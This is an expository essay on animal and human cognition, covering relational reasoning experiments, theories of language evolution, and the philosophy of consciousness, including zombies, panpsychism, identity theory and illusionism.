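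A difference in kind could have sources other than missing intermediates. In a commentary on the article, the psychologist Gordon Burghardt revives some distinctions that the philosopher Mortimer Adler drew in 1968. Adler called a difference in kind "superficial" if it is real but results from a continuous change in something else, as when steady cooling turns liquid water into solid ice. He called a difference "radical" if it requires an entirely new factor. Adler thought that humans differ radically from animals, because he could not conceive how natural processes could have given language and conceptual thought to any animal.

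Darwin's conditional is false for gaps left by extinction and for differences like that between water and ice. It is true by definition if "discontinuous" means that no natural process could lead from one mind to the other. Anyone using it against a natural explanation would then first have to show that no such process exists, which is the point in dispute.

Bringsjord and colleagues offer a formal definition of continuity and say it settles the debate in favour of Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli. A definition might settle whether human and animal reasoning are continuous in the defined sense, but not where human reasoning came from. Bringsjord and colleagues themselves note that the three psychologists do not endorse Darwin's conditional.

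### Relations between relations

A preschool child can see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its kennel, even though the animals look nothing alike and neither do their homes. Penn and colleagues argue that only humans can compare relations in this way, by the roles that things play in them. They say other animals notice relations they can perceive, such as one thing looking like another, but cannot reason about how those relations are related.

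One common test seems to show otherwise. An animal sees a sample pair and must choose between two other pairs. If the sample is AA, the correct choice is BB, not CD. If the sample is EF, it is GH, not JJ. Apes have passed this test, and baboons and pigeons have passed versions with more items in each set.

Penn and colleagues think the animals merely judge how varied each set looks. They cite a 2001 experiment in which Joël Fagot and colleagues trained two baboons and two people on sets of 16 icons that were either all alike or all different. Both species learned the task. The researchers then cut the sample to two icons. This made almost no difference to the people. The baboons did as well as before when the two icons matched, but fell to chance when the icons differed.

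Entropy, a standard measure of variety, accounts for this pattern. It is 0 for any set of identical icons and log₂ n for a set of n different icons, which is 4 for sixteen icons and 1 for two. Cutting the sample from sixteen icons to two therefore brings the entropy of an "all different" set much closer to that of an "all alike" set, which stays at 0. An animal that judges variety should have trouble with small samples only when the icons differ, as the baboons did. Most people, by contrast, treat any difference at all as "different".

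In another study, baboons learned to judge whether two objects looked the same and to sort objects into food and non-food. They then had to treat two foods as "the same" even if they looked different, and needed an average of 14,576 more trials before they judged new pairs correctly 80% of the time. This is hard to explain if they already had a general idea of sameness and only had to learn which kind counted.

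The best evidence for analogy in an animal comes from Sarah, a chimpanzee trained to use plastic symbols. In 1981 researchers reported that she judged a padlock and key to be related in the same way as a tin can and can opener. Nobody has repeated that test, but later tests with geometric shapes showed that she was counting changes. She matched a change of colour and shape with a change of size and filling because each pair involved two changes.

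The evidence about causes is weaker. A capuchin monkey learned to push food through a tube without letting it drop into a trap. When the experimenters turned the tube over so that the trap was harmless, the monkey still avoided it. Penn and colleagues conclude that it had misunderstood the trap, but the monkey lost nothing by avoiding a harmless hole, so it had no reason to change its habit. They also found no compelling evidence that animals reason from effects to unobserved causes. The later experiment in which chimpanzees seemed to treat a stone as the cause of a rattle counts against this, although Penn and colleagues mainly doubted that animals reason about causes that nobody can ever see, such as gravity.

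In one of the many commentaries printed with the article, Louis Herman and colleagues objected that dolphins can combine rules in new ways. They had taught a dolphin called Akeakamai to follow sequences of gestures telling her to take one object to another. She had also learned to press one paddle if an object they named was in her tank and a "no" paddle if it was not. The first time they asked her to take something to an object that was missing, she carried it to the "no" paddle. She had combined two things she had learned separately, which similarity between the objects cannot explain. Penn and colleagues replied that Herman's dolphins never showed that they could understand sentences with one phrase nested inside another. That may be true, but it is a narrower difference than an inability to reason about relations between relations.

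Dedre Gentner and Stella Christie accepted the gap but attributed more of it to language. Five chimpanzees took the matching test with pairs, and all passed except the one that had not learned any symbols. Three-year-old children choose at random in the same test, but do much better if somebody gives them a label such as "double". Penn and colleagues answer that even two-item sets differ in entropy, so learning symbols may have taught the chimpanzees to attend to a small difference in variety. They also point to three orangutans and a gorilla that passed a version with pairs without symbol training. Symbols are therefore probably not necessary to pass the test, but the children's results suggest that symbols help, and that part of the difference between adult humans and apes comes from what children learn.

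Other commentators complained that the article names the human difference without explaining it. The linguist Derek Bickerton compared it to saying that opium makes people sleepy because of its "dormitive property". Penn and colleagues admit that they can't fully explain how the ability evolved, but they offer a computer model called LISA as a partial answer. To represent "John loves Mary", a system has to keep track of who does the loving. LISA does this by activating the unit for John at the same time as the unit for the lover, and the unit for Mary at the same time as the unit for the beloved. Its designers added this mechanism to a simpler network that stores each combination as a whole. The model shows that relational reasoning can be added to an older system, but it doesn't show that our ancestors acquired it this way.

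### One new operation

In *Why Only Us* (2016), the linguists Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky propose a more specific and more sudden difference. They trace human language to a single operation, Merge, which joins two items into a unit that it can then join to something else. "Small dogs and cats" can mean that only the dogs are small, if we join "small" to "dogs" first, or that both are small, if we join "small" to "dogs and cats". Someone with ten words who could join two of them only once would have at most 100 two-word phrases, but someone who can also join the results can always make a longer phrase. Berwick and Chomsky think that a small change in the brain made this possible, since an operation either applies to its own results or does not.

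In *What made us “hunter-gatherers of words”*, Boeckx (2023) argues that comparisons of our genes with those of Neanderthals and Denisovans, our closest extinct relatives, have not revealed the "big bang" mutation that this account predicts, and probably never will. The genetic changes specific to our lineage seem to have appeared piecemeal. Boeckx also rejects the opposite view, that our common ancestor with Neanderthals already had language like ours. Our lineage is at least twice as old as the 200,000 years scientists once estimated, which leaves plenty of time for differences to build up.

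The ability also may not have had to appear all at once. *The recursive grammar of mental time travel* distinguishes two ways of building structures within structures. "I saw the man who fed the dog that chased the cat" adds each new part at the end, so we can process it piece by piece. "The cat that the dog that the man fed chased ran away" puts one clause inside another, so we have to hold unfinished parts in memory, and most people lose track. A species could therefore handle deeper nesting as its memory improved. Berwick and Chomsky could answer that memory limits only how far we can use the operation, much as a shortage of paper limits long multiplication. Even then, gradual improvements in memory could account for much of the difference in what speakers can do.

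Even a single sudden step would not need a cause outside nature. In *An Evolutionary Framework for the Acquisition of Symbolic Cognition by Homo sapiens* (2008), the palaeoanthropologist Ian Tattersall argues that human symbolic thought differs in quality from anything in other animals and did not result from slow improvement by selection. He thinks a change in the brain at the origin of our species happened to make such thought possible, and that people discovered this potential later, perhaps by inventing language. He points out that new kinds of tools seldom appeared at the same time as new kinds of human. For instance, the makers of the first stone tools, about 2.5 million years ago, probably had brains little larger than an ape's.

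Boeckx thinks that newer evidence has removed the supposed delay between modern bodies and modern behaviour, which weakens Tattersall's account. But the account is still a useful test of Darwin's conditional, because Tattersall accepts a discontinuity and denies that natural selection produced symbolic thought, yet names only natural causes. Even if gradual selection can't explain symbolic thought, a natural explanation could still work, because selection is only one of the processes that can change a species.

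### Mechanisms and kinds

In *Darwin and the golden rule*, the philosopher Paul Thagard (2022) suggests deciding whether a difference is one of kind by looking for mechanisms with emergent properties. On the traditional definition in *The Material Mind*, a property of a whole is emergent only if none of its parts has it. For example, a haemoglobin molecule picks up and releases oxygen, which none of its atoms can do alone. This needs only *weak emergence*, in which the new property follows in principle from the parts and their arrangement.

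Thagard thinks that recursive thinking, in which one thought contains another, is an emergent ability that only humans have. He argues that the Golden Rule depends on it. To treat you as I would want you to treat me, I presumably have to imagine being you and wanting something from me. He concludes that Darwin was wrong about minds in general and about the Golden Rule, which Darwin thought extended thinking found in animals.

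Thagard's test has the advantage of directing us to look for a mechanism, whereas words like "profound" and "immense" don't explain how a mind works. It also makes differences in kind very common. A colony of ants can do things that no single ant can, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* describes even a tornado as seeming to differ in kind from the dust and debris that make it up. The step from single cells to animals with brains would surely count too. If humans differ in kind from apes in this sense, they are one case among many, and the difference doesn't place them outside nature any more than it does ant colonies.

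It is less certain than Thagard suggests that only humans think recursively. In 2006 researchers reported that starlings could learn a pattern of sounds with one part nested inside another. Penn and colleagues reply that the birds may not have needed recursion to solve the task and did not extend the pattern to new sounds. *Recursive Combination Has Adaptability in Diversifiability of Production and Material Culture* discusses the psychologist Robin Dunbar's proposal of a gradual origin, in which nested sentences grew out of a simpler ability to think about what others have in mind.

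### How small steps can produce a sharp change

Thagard says that changes in kind have tipping points. A random network shows how identical small steps can reach one. Take a million points and join pairs of them at random, one link at a time. Let c be the average number of links per point, and S the share of points in the biggest connected cluster.

A point is outside that cluster only if none of its links leads into it. On average, cS links from a point would lead there, and when links are random the chance of having none is e^(−cS). So

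1 − S = e^(−cS), or S = 1 − e^(−cS)

S = 0 always satisfies this equation. If c is 1 or less, it is the only solution, so no cluster holds more than a tiny share of the points. When c is above 1, a second solution gives the size of the biggest cluster. At c = 1.5 this solution is about 0.58, since 1.5 × 0.58 = 0.87 and e^(−0.87) is about 0.42.

| Average links per point | Share of points in the biggest cluster |
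|---|---|
| 0.9 | Close to 0 |
| 1.1 | About 18% |
| 1.5 | About 58% |
| 2 | About 80% |

In a network of a million points, raising the average number of links per point from 0.9 to 1.1 increases the total from 450,000 links to 550,000. The biggest cluster grows from a tiny fraction of the points to about 176,000 of them, although all the links are of the same kind. The two networks differ only in degree in their number of links, but only the second has a large share of its points able to reach one another.

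This example illustrates how thresholds work and is not a model of the brain. Nerve cells don't connect at random, and nobody has shown that human reasoning depends on a threshold of this sort. But the example shows that a gradual change can produce a sharp difference. Penn and colleagues make a similar point in answering the charge that they contradict themselves by calling the human difference one of both degree and kind. They hold that species' brains differ in how closely they approximate a system that manipulates symbols by rules, and that this difference of degree produces different kinds of reasoning.

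Thresholds revive Wallace's difficulty that selection favours only what is already useful. If a large cluster were useful only once it existed, selection would not favour the first 450,000 links for their part in it. Each link would have to be useful in some other way, or at least do little harm. Penn and colleagues suggest that reasoning about relations could have helped a tool-using ape surrounded by scheming rivals long before anyone could put such thoughts into words. That is plausible, but they have no direct evidence for it.

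We can watch such a change in children. Elizabeth Hallinan and Valerie Kuhlmeier describe a test in which a child sees where a toy is in a scale model of a room, then looks for the real toy in the real room. Children under three have difficulty. Three-year-olds succeed if each hiding place looks different, and by five they can also tell identical hiding places apart by position. Hallinan and Kuhlmeier see no strong discontinuity here and conclude that apes may lie on the same continuum. Their conclusion about apes does not follow, because a child inherits a human brain that took millions of years to evolve. But the children's progress does show that a creature can gain an ability it lacked through ordinary growth and learning alone.

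### Shared goals and learned skills

Two psychologists have tried to describe gradual routes to the human mind in more detail. *Human thinking, shared intentionality, and egocentric biases* summarises Michael Tomasello's account in *A Natural History of Human Thinking*. He takes thinking to mean calling up experiences that are not happening now, working out what would follow from them, and monitoring where this might lead. He grants that some other animals can do this. In his account, our ancestors changed mainly in how they worked together. They began to share goals, with each partner keeping track of both roles, and later formed groups with common customs and rules.

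Two people carrying a sofa downstairs show why cooperation might affect thinking. The one at the bottom can't see the lamp behind her, so the other has to consider what she can see and warn her. If they disagree about whether the sofa will fit round the corner, each has to give the other a reason. People who depended on such cooperation for food would have gained from each small improvement in it, and over time they could have learned to check their own ideas as a partner would.

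Herman's dolphins look like an exception to the claim that only humans share goals. He taught pairs of dolphins one sign for acting together and another for doing anything they liked. When he combined the signs, the two dolphins performed the same action in close synchrony. One pair produced 79 different actions this way, 23 of which were new. Penn and colleagues point out that one dolphin may have copied the other very quickly. Herman's group found slight delays in some cases but no consistent leader, so copying is still possible if the dolphins took turns leading.

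Cecilia Heyes gives culture a larger role. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), she argues that people learn some of their mental skills from others, as well as what to think. Reading is the clearest example. It is a specialised skill that changes the brain, but writing is only a few thousand years old, so people can't have evolved a separate capacity for reading. Heyes thinks children may also acquire imitation, language and the ability to understand other minds from the people around them. This idea fits well with the case of the Nicaraguan signers who became better at predicting the effects of false beliefs after they learned more signs for thinking, but we can't tell from one case how far it extends.

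Heyes's account leaves open what people must inherit to learn such skills, and Boeckx asks what biology lies behind the "factory" that makes the gadgets. Apes that grow up among people learn a good deal, but none has acquired the mind of an ordinary five-year-old, so culture needs a suitable brain to work on. Boeckx suggests that our ancestors became less aggressive and less wary of new things, as domesticated animals do. He and a colleague compared 488 genes for receptors of chemical signals in the brain across 14 domesticated species, and found repeated signs of selection on genes that help control stress. If something similar happened to humans, they could have lived in larger and calmer groups, with more to learn and more people to learn it from. The comparison supports this idea but doesn't show that it happened in humans.

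Tomasello attributes more of the difference between human and other animal minds to an evolved ability to share goals, while Heyes attributes more of it to learning. On either account, many small changes could have led to reasoning that no other living animal can match. Both accounts concern cognition, and neither settles when experience began.

### Finding a difference and assuming one

Penn and colleagues present the human difference as a finding rather than a starting assumption, so the methodological claim allows it. When critics objected that nobody could test it without language, Penn and colleagues listed experiments that an animal could pass without words. They would have to give up some of their claims if a chimpanzee passed.

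Researchers can still build an assumption about humans into the way they make the comparison. R. Allen Gardner, who raised chimpanzees in a homelike setting and taught them signs, complained that many studies compare apes from bare cages with children from comfortable homes. He also described Basso, a chimpanzee in Frankfurt who seemed to do arithmetic by choosing numbered cards. In 1917 the psychologist Karl Marbe asked her trainer to think of wrong answers, and Basso chose those. Further tests showed that she picked whichever card the trainer looked at. Gardner pointed out that experimenters today often sit in full view of the children and apes they test, so their expectations could produce the differences they report. Researchers can partly correct for these problems by giving both species similar upbringings where possible and hiding the answers from whoever runs the test.

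A fair test could still show that only humans reason about relations between relations. Adler would have taken this as a reason to look for something immaterial, because he could not imagine how such reasoning could have arisen naturally. Under the methodological claim, researchers would instead investigate which brain mechanism does the reasoning, how children acquire the ability, and how its simpler forms were useful to ancestors who did not yet have the full ability.

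## Can experience come from matter that has none?

Suppose Tomasello or Heyes is right, and we can explain step by step how people came to reason, cooperate and talk. We would then know how the woman with the burnt hand could work out that the stove was hot and warn her son, but we still might not know why the burn hurt. That is a separate problem, and it applies to a mouse's pain as much as to a person's.

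### What is left over

The philosopher David Chalmers named the hard problem. His paper *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995) contrasts it with several "easy" problems, such as how a creature tells things apart, directs its attention, controls its behaviour or reports its own mental states. He expected these to take a century or two of difficult work, but called them easy because we know what a solution would look like. Each is about how something gets done, so we solve it by finding a mechanism that does it. Biologists explain most things this way. Once we know how DNA stores and passes on hereditary information, there is no further question about what makes it genetic material, because that is all a gene has to do.

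Pain seems different, because it still makes sense to ask why a burn hurts after we have explained everything it makes a person do. Chalmers complains that many writers on consciousness begin with this question and then answer an easier one. In 1990, for example, Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed that consciousness depends on rhythms of 35 to 75 cycles a second in the brain's cortex. These rhythms might help the brain connect an object's colour with its shape, but that wouldn't explain why seeing the object feels like anything. Villarreal (2024), in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and Neurobiological Naturalism*, makes a similar complaint about Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt, who claim to have explained how nervous systems produce experience by listing the features they think are enough for it.

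Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, set out the point as an argument.

1. Physical accounts explain at most structure and function, meaning how things are arranged and what they do.
2. Explaining structure and function is not enough to explain experience.
3. So no physical account can explain experience.

This argument is only about what we can explain, so someone could accept it and still think that pain is a physical process that we can't explain in physical terms. Chalmers uses a thought experiment to argue against that view as well.

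### An unfeeling mouse

A mouse treads on a hot pipe, squeals, licks its paw and keeps away from the pipe afterwards. Imagine a copy of the mouse with every atom in the same place. The same physical causes are at work in the copy, so it also squeals, licks its paw and keeps away, but it feels nothing. Philosophers call such a creature a *zombie*. Chalmers argues as follows.

1. We can conceive of a creature that is physically identical to a conscious being but has no experience.
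2. If we can conceive of such a creature, it is possible, at least in a universe very different from ours.
3. If it is possible, experience is something over and above the physical facts.
4. So experience is not physical.

Chalmers doesn't think that zombies exist, and he doubts that our laws of nature allow them. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on zombies explains that the argument only needs them to be possible in principle. Putting every brick of a wall in place is enough to make the wall, but if zombies are possible, God could have put every particle of the mouse in place and still had work to do to make it feel. Chalmers borrows the image of God at work from the philosopher Saul Kripke.

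The argument applies to any creature that has experience, human or not, whether or not it can reason or speak. In a more general version, Chalmers lets P stand for all the truths about microscopic physical things, and Q for any truth about experience, such as "this woman is in pain" or "this mouse is in pain". If P could be true while Q was false, then materialism, the view that everything is physical, is false. We may be less sure that mice feel pain, since they can't tell us, but that is a doubt about which animals have experience, not about whether physics could explain it. A person can therefore deny that experience has a physical explanation without treating humans as an exception. Unlike Descartes, who separated creatures that talk and reason from everything else, Chalmers separates experience from matter wherever experience occurs. Wallace did the same when he argued that a thousand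 unconscious particles are no more conscious than one.

Chalmers concludes that experience is a basic feature of the world. In the nineteenth century, physicists failed to explain electricity and magnetism mechanically, so they added electric charge to their list of basic properties and looked for the laws that govern it. Chalmers wants to treat experience the same way and look for laws that link it to physical processes. He calls this view *naturalistic dualism*. If he is right, the first animal with feelings could have come from matter without any, once the right physical process occurred. The same laws would hold for mice and people, though nothing would explain why they hold.

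The philosopher Frank Jackson argued for the same conclusion by imagining Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees red, she seems to learn something new, so the physical facts can't have been all the facts. Maxwell, who had published a similar argument in 1966, draws a milder lesson from it in *The Mind-Body Problem and Explanatory Dualism* (2000). He argues that physicists describe only what they need to predict how things change, which is why somebody blind from birth can master optics. Physics leaves out the look of red because nobody designed it to include such things, and this doesn't make experience unreal or unintelligible. Maxwell thinks we understand another creature's experience differently, by imagining ourselves in its place.

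This explains well why no physics textbook describes what pain is like. But Maxwell also holds that nothing could explain why a certain brain process comes with a certain feeling. If that is true, even a complete history of the first animals would not explain why any of them felt anything.

### Consciousness at the origin of things

If experience appeared where there had been none, evolution seems to have made a leap. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James described evolution as the rearrangement of unchanging materials. The atoms that now make up our brains once drifted in a cloud of gas, and we can explain how they got there without adding anything new. But the first consciousness seems to be something new, and calling it very faint doesn't solve the problem. James compared this defense to that of a girl in a novel who excuses her illegitimate baby by saying that it was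 a very small one. If evolution is to work smoothly, he wrote, consciousness must have been there in some form "at the very origin of things". Every atom would have had its own atom of consciousness, and these would have joined to form minds as the atoms joined to form brains.

James was describing what a consistent evolutionist ought to believe, but later in the same chapter he argued that this view could not be true. Others accepted it, including William Clifford. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism*, Clifford argued in 1874 that nobody can identify the point in our ancestry where consciousness first appeared, so even an amoeba must have something of the same nature as our consciousness.

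This argument from continuity is weak by itself, because small steps can produce a sharp change, as when cooling water freezes or a random network suddenly develops one huge cluster. A panpsychist needs a reason to think that experience could not arise in this way. Strawson (2006) offers one in *Realistic Monism*. A single water molecule is not liquid, but a large number of them can be, and we understand why once we know that the molecules slide past one another instead of locking into a lattice. Both the molecules and the liquid are matters of shape, size, position and movement, so the liquidity follows from the facts about the molecules, which makes it a case of weak emergence. Strawson thinks we cannot even imagine a similar account of how wholly unfeeling particles could add up to a feeling. He compares the idea to building a solid object out of points that have no size.

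Strawson argues that experience could come from unfeeling matter only by strong emergence, in which nothing about the parts accounts for the new property. He rejects this possibility: "Emergence can't be brute." If nothing about the particles made feeling appear, its appearance would be a miracle every time. Since he is certain that experience exists and thinks that everything is physical, he concludes that at least some of the basic constituents of matter must already involve experience.

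This sounds less strange when we consider what physicists know about matter. Strawson quotes the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who said that physics consists of readings on instruments. It describes how an electron behaves, but not what an electron is in itself. The only matter we know in any other way is our own brain, and there we find experience. Eddington thought it "rather silly" to assume that matter is of a kind inconsistent with thought and then wonder where thought comes from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most panpsychists today hold only that some basic things have extremely simple experience. Panpsychists don't have to say that electrons have hopes or that a rock has a mind.

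Thomas Nagel had reached a similar conclusion in 1979, from four premises.

1. Living things consist entirely of matter, and any matter could become part of one.
2. Mental states are real properties of living things.
3. All the properties of a complex organism follow intelligibly from the properties of its parts.
4. Mental states do not follow from physical properties alone.

If these are all true, matter must have some non-physical properties from which mental states follow. Nagel called this panpsychism, but the properties need not be experiences. They could be unknown properties that give rise to experience only in certain combinations, a view known as *panprotopsychism*. Experience would then have come from matter that had none, though that matter would have properties physicists don't describe. Strawson tries to rule this out too, but according to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that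 he succeeds. We may be unable to imagine such a property only because nobody has thought of it yet.

Both arguments also depend on the premise that there is no strong emergence, which Chalmers's laws would violate. Strawson allows that the basic properties of matter might exist for no reason, and it isn't obvious why a law linking brain processes to feelings could not be equally basic. Such a law would be strange, because the basic laws we know apply to simple things everywhere, whereas this one might have had nothing to apply to until brains evolved. That is a reason to doubt the law, but it doesn't make it impossible.

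### A hundred feelings and no mind

If particles have experiences, a panpsychist has to explain how billions of these experiences make up the single experience of a mouse. The philosopher Herbert Spencer argued that feelings do combine. He pointed out that we hear up to about sixteen taps a second as separate noises but faster taps as one continuous tone, and concluded that units of feeling had fused. James replied that the fusion could take place in the nerves, before there is any feeling. A frog's muscle twitches at each electric shock when the shocks are far enough apart, but stays contracted when they come quickly enough. Likewise, many taps may cause one steady process in the brain, which comes with one feeling.

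James also thought that the idea that feelings combine made no sense. If we pack a hundred feelings together as closely as we can, each is still the same feeling, "ignorant of what the other feelings are and mean". If a feeling of the whole group then appeared, it would be a hundred-and-first feeling, and we could not have deduced it from the others. He imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a sentence and crowding them together. However hard each man thinks of his word, nobody thinks the sentence. James compared the mistake to supposing that the square of *a* plus the square of *b* is the square of *a* + *b*, which for 3 and 4 would make 9 + 16 equal to 49.

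Philosophers now call this the *combination problem*. Sam Coleman argues that small minds can't make up a large one the way bricks make up a wall, with nothing added, because a point of view leaves some experiences out as well as including others. If one subject experiences only red and another only blue, a mind containing both points of view would have to experience only red and also only blue.

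Philip Goff turns the zombie argument against panpsychism. He asks us to conceive of a physical duplicate of a human being whose particles each have tiny experiences, but which has no experience as a whole. If the unfeeling mouse shows that physical facts are not enough for experience, this creature shows that the experiences of particles are not enough either. Strawson's paper was published with seventeen commentaries, according to Stubenberg's review of *Consciousness and Its Place in Nature*. In one of them, Goff objected that panpsychism also requires brute emergence, from small experiences to large ones. Goff has since become a panpsychist, but the difficulty of getting from small experiences to large ones remains.

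William Seager and Hedda Hassel Mørch suggest that the small subjects fuse into a large one and stop existing separately. This avoids Coleman's contradiction and James's hundred-and-first feeling, since only one subject is left. Other panpsychists keep the small subjects and say that together they cause a new, larger one. Both proposals seem to need something to determine when a new subject appears, much as Chalmers needs laws for when experience appears, although here experience at least comes from other experience. A third group starts with a conscious universe instead of conscious particles, so they don't have to build a large mind from small ones. But they have to explain how one subject could contain many creatures that don't feel each other's experiences.

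Panpsychists generally admit that they have no adequate solution to the combination problem. The encyclopedia compares their position with Darwin's, since modern genetics developed only decades after Darwin and Wallace proposed natural selection. This comparison is too generous, because natural selection explained a great deal about fossils, island species and pigeons without genetics, while panpsychists can't explain the experience of even a single mouse without solving the combination problem. James later accepted panpsychism despite his objections.

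### Selection and behaviour

In Scientific American's *Understanding Consciousness Goes Beyond Exploring Brain Chemistry*, Goff argues against the Darwinian explanation that animals feel pain because pain helped their ancestors survive. His reasoning is that natural selection depends on what animals do, and an unfeeling mechanism could produce anything an animal does because of what it feels. He cites progress in robotics and artificial intelligence as evidence that complex behaviour doesn't need experience, which assumes that those systems have none.

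The equation that Skyrms used for signalling, in which a trait spreads if the animals that have it score above the average, makes the argument precise. Suppose that a share *x* of the mice in a field feel pain and the rest don't, but that all of them avoid injury equally well. Both kinds have the same score, *s*, so the average is also *s*:

dx/dt = x(s − s) = 0

Selection therefore leaves the share of feeling mice where it was, whether that is 1% or 99%.

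But the argument depends on both kinds of mouse existing. They could not be exact physical copies, since Chalmers himself doubts that our laws of nature allow zombies. The unfeeling mice would need different machinery that worked just as well. Such machinery may be possible, but it may never have arisen. If the only machinery that arose for avoiding injury was the kind that feels, selection would have spread feeling along with it.

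Selection often spreads features that make no difference to survival because they accompany features that do. Hearts thump, for example, because selection favoured pumping, and a pump with valves like ours makes a noise. Experience might have spread in the same way. However, physiologists can explain why closing valves make a noise, but nobody can yet explain why certain brain processes feel like something. Goff is therefore right that selection alone doesn't solve the hard problem, but he hasn't given a separate reason to think that experience is non-physical.

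Goff suggests instead that experience leads to new kinds of behaviour that physics alone could never produce, and that conscious animals survived better because of it. This would at least give selection something to act on. Scientists can test the claim, because if it is true, they should find brain processes that nobody could predict from the chemistry, even in principle. David Papineau argued in 2001 that neuroscience and cell biology show no sign of such processes. Goff replies that we know too little about how brains work at the cellular level to have noticed them. That justifies looking further, but it doesn't make such processes any more likely to be found.

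The match between our feelings and our needs is better evidence that experience affects behaviour. Burns hurt, and food is pleasant when we are hungry. If feelings had no effect on behaviour, natural selection could not have produced this match, and a burn might have felt pleasant while still making us pull away. The simpler explanation is that pain itself makes a mouse avoid a hot pipe, though one could instead suppose that a basic law of nature happens to pair feelings with suitable behaviour.

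### If pain is a brain process

According to the *identity theory*, pain is a process in the brain, just as water is H2O. Scientists discovered what water is by investigation, not by thinking about the word "water", and they might discover what pain is in a similar way. Suppose villagers discover that the author of some anonymous letters is the postmistress. They can ask why she wrote them, but it makes no sense to ask what mechanism ensures that the author is in the post office whenever the postmistress is, because they are the same person. According to identity theorists, asking how a brain process *produces* pain also mistakes one thing for two.

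If pain is the activity of certain nerve cells, as identity theorists hold, then natural selection favoured pain whenever it favoured that activity. Pain could move a mouse's muscles because nerve cells can. The first pain would have appeared with the first such activity, without any special law or conscious atoms. Identity theorists can accept that we can imagine a physical copy of the mouse that feels nothing. They deny that such a copy is possible, just as water without H2O is impossible even though people could once easily imagine it.

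Chalmers replies that other identities follow from the rest of what we know. Someone who knew all the physical facts could work out that H2O is what fills the rivers, freezes in winter and quenches thirst, and so could deduce that water is H2O. But nobody could deduce from the physical facts about nerve cells that their activity hurts, so the identity theorist just has to accept that it does. Chalmers says that elsewhere in science, when we can't derive a connection from anything more basic, we call it a law of nature. He accuses identity theorists of calling such a law an identity in order to save materialism.

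The comparison with water has another weakness. When we imagine that water is not H2O, we are imagining some other liquid that looks and tastes like water, and such a liquid may well be possible. We can't explain the unfeeling mouse in the same way, because anything that felt exactly like pain would be pain.

Identity theorists have several answers. Papineau holds that identities never need explaining. Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker deny that we could deduce even the truth about water from microscopic physics. Brian Loar thinks the gap arises because we have two very different ways of thinking about the same thing. A scientist can think of pain as the activity of certain cells, and can also think of it by remembering a burn. No reasoning leads from the description of the cells to the memory, even if both are about the same process. Similarly, a complete map of a city doesn't tell you which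 street you are standing in, even though it leaves out no streets.

This shows how there could be a gap in our understanding without a gap in nature, which weakens the inference from what we can conceive to what is possible. But it doesn't show that pain *is* a brain process. Chalmers's laws and the identity theory both predict that the same brain activity will always come with the same feeling, so no brain scan could decide between them. The identity theory is simpler because it treats the activity and the feeling as one thing, while Chalmers needs two things and a law to connect them. However, nobody can say why pain is this particular brain activity and not some other.

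### The comparison with life

Many people once believed that chemistry could never explain life. In *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness*, Dennett (1996) imagines a vitalist, someone who thinks that living things contain a special vital ingredient. The vitalist tells a group of biologists that they may explain growth, reproduction, metabolism and self-repair, but that these are only the easy problems of life. The hard problem remains, the vitalist says, because we can imagine something that does all this without being alive. Dennett answers that the vitalist can't really imagine this, because being alive consists of doing things like these, and once we have explained them all, nothing is left to explain. He thinks we will find the same with consciousness.

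Chalmers denies that real vitalists argued like this. They agreed that functions such as growth and reproduction were what needed explaining, and doubted only that physical mechanisms could perform them. C. D. Broad, for instance, was a vitalist who held that "being alive" simply means behaving in certain ways. When biochemists found the mechanisms, the doubts disappeared. Chalmers has no such doubts about the mechanisms of the brain. He also points out that the vital spirit was a hypothesis, which biologists could drop when they no longer needed it, whereas pain is one of the things we set out to explain.

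Dennett replies that what amazes us about consciousness is what it does. His examples from his own life are delight, distraction, the inability to keep more than a few things in mind, and the memory of a loved one's death, which can move him to tears. He says these are all a matter of functions, and that without them there is nothing left to wonder about. He also objects that physicists had independent evidence for electric charge, whereas Chalmers's only evidence for experience as a basic property is his belief in it. By the same reasoning, Dennett argues, we could call cuteness a basic property of physics because some things are obviously cute.

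Dennett's examples do not prove his point. Taking the skin off a drum stops the sound, but that doesn't show that the sound is the skin. A sad memory makes people cry and also feels a certain way, and explaining the crying may not explain the feeling. We can explain why people find kittens cute without supposing that cuteness is anything more than this reaction, but whether we can explain pain in the same way is the point in dispute.

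The history of vitalism gives us a reason to be careful with the unfeeling mouse. What people can conceive depends on what they know. Someone who knows little chemistry may think they can imagine water boiling at room temperature and normal pressure with its molecules exactly as they are, but they have only failed to notice the contradiction. Perhaps somebody who fully understood a mouse's brain would find it equally impossible to imagine an unfeeling copy. Chalmers answers that more neuroscience will only give us more structure and function. That may be true, but everyone who has tried to imagine the unfeeling mouse so far has known only a fraction of what goes on in a mouse's brain.

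### Might experience only seem to exist?

Another way to avoid the hard problem is to deny that we have the kind of experience that causes it. The philosopher Keith Frankish named this view illusionism. According to Closer To Truth's *Frankish's Illusionism*, he thinks consciousness is real but not what it seems. "We certainly have conscious experiences," he writes in a passage quoted in *Are Feels Real*, and he counts pain and pleasure among them. He denies only that they have the mysterious inner qualities, or *qualia*, that philosophers attribute to them.

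An illusionist therefore has to explain why we are so sure that such qualities exist. When the woman burns her hand, her brain registers the damage, turns her attention to it and makes her want to protect the hand. Perhaps her brain also tracks its own activity, but only crudely, leaving out how that activity works. She would then judge that she has a simple, indescribable pain. Dennett compares consciousness with a stage trick. If people say they watched a magician cut someone in half, we should look for hidden compartments before we revise physics.

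Strawson thinks that this view defeats itself, because seeming to have rich experience is already having it. If it seems to you that you are in pain, with all the hurt that pain involves, then you are in pain. A stick in water, by contrast, can seem bent without being bent, because its appearance is separate from its shape. Karak (2024), in *What if We Seem to Seem and Not Seem*, similarly objects that the illusions seem to involve experience as much as anything else does.

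Illusionists answer that "seem" can mean having a certain feeling, as when the bath seems hot, or being inclined to believe something, as when it seems that a train will be late. Strawson's objection works only if the illusion is a feeling, and illusionists say it is a belief. In a 2018 exchange with Strawson, Dennett denied having said that there is no consciousness. He claimed that people are mistaken about what it is. In his view, we don't learn what experiences are by having them, any more than a patient learns what cancer is by having it. Strawson quoted an earlier paper in which Dennett wrote that "there are no real seemings", and that our judgements are about qualia in the way that novels are about their characters, who can be described in detail without existing.

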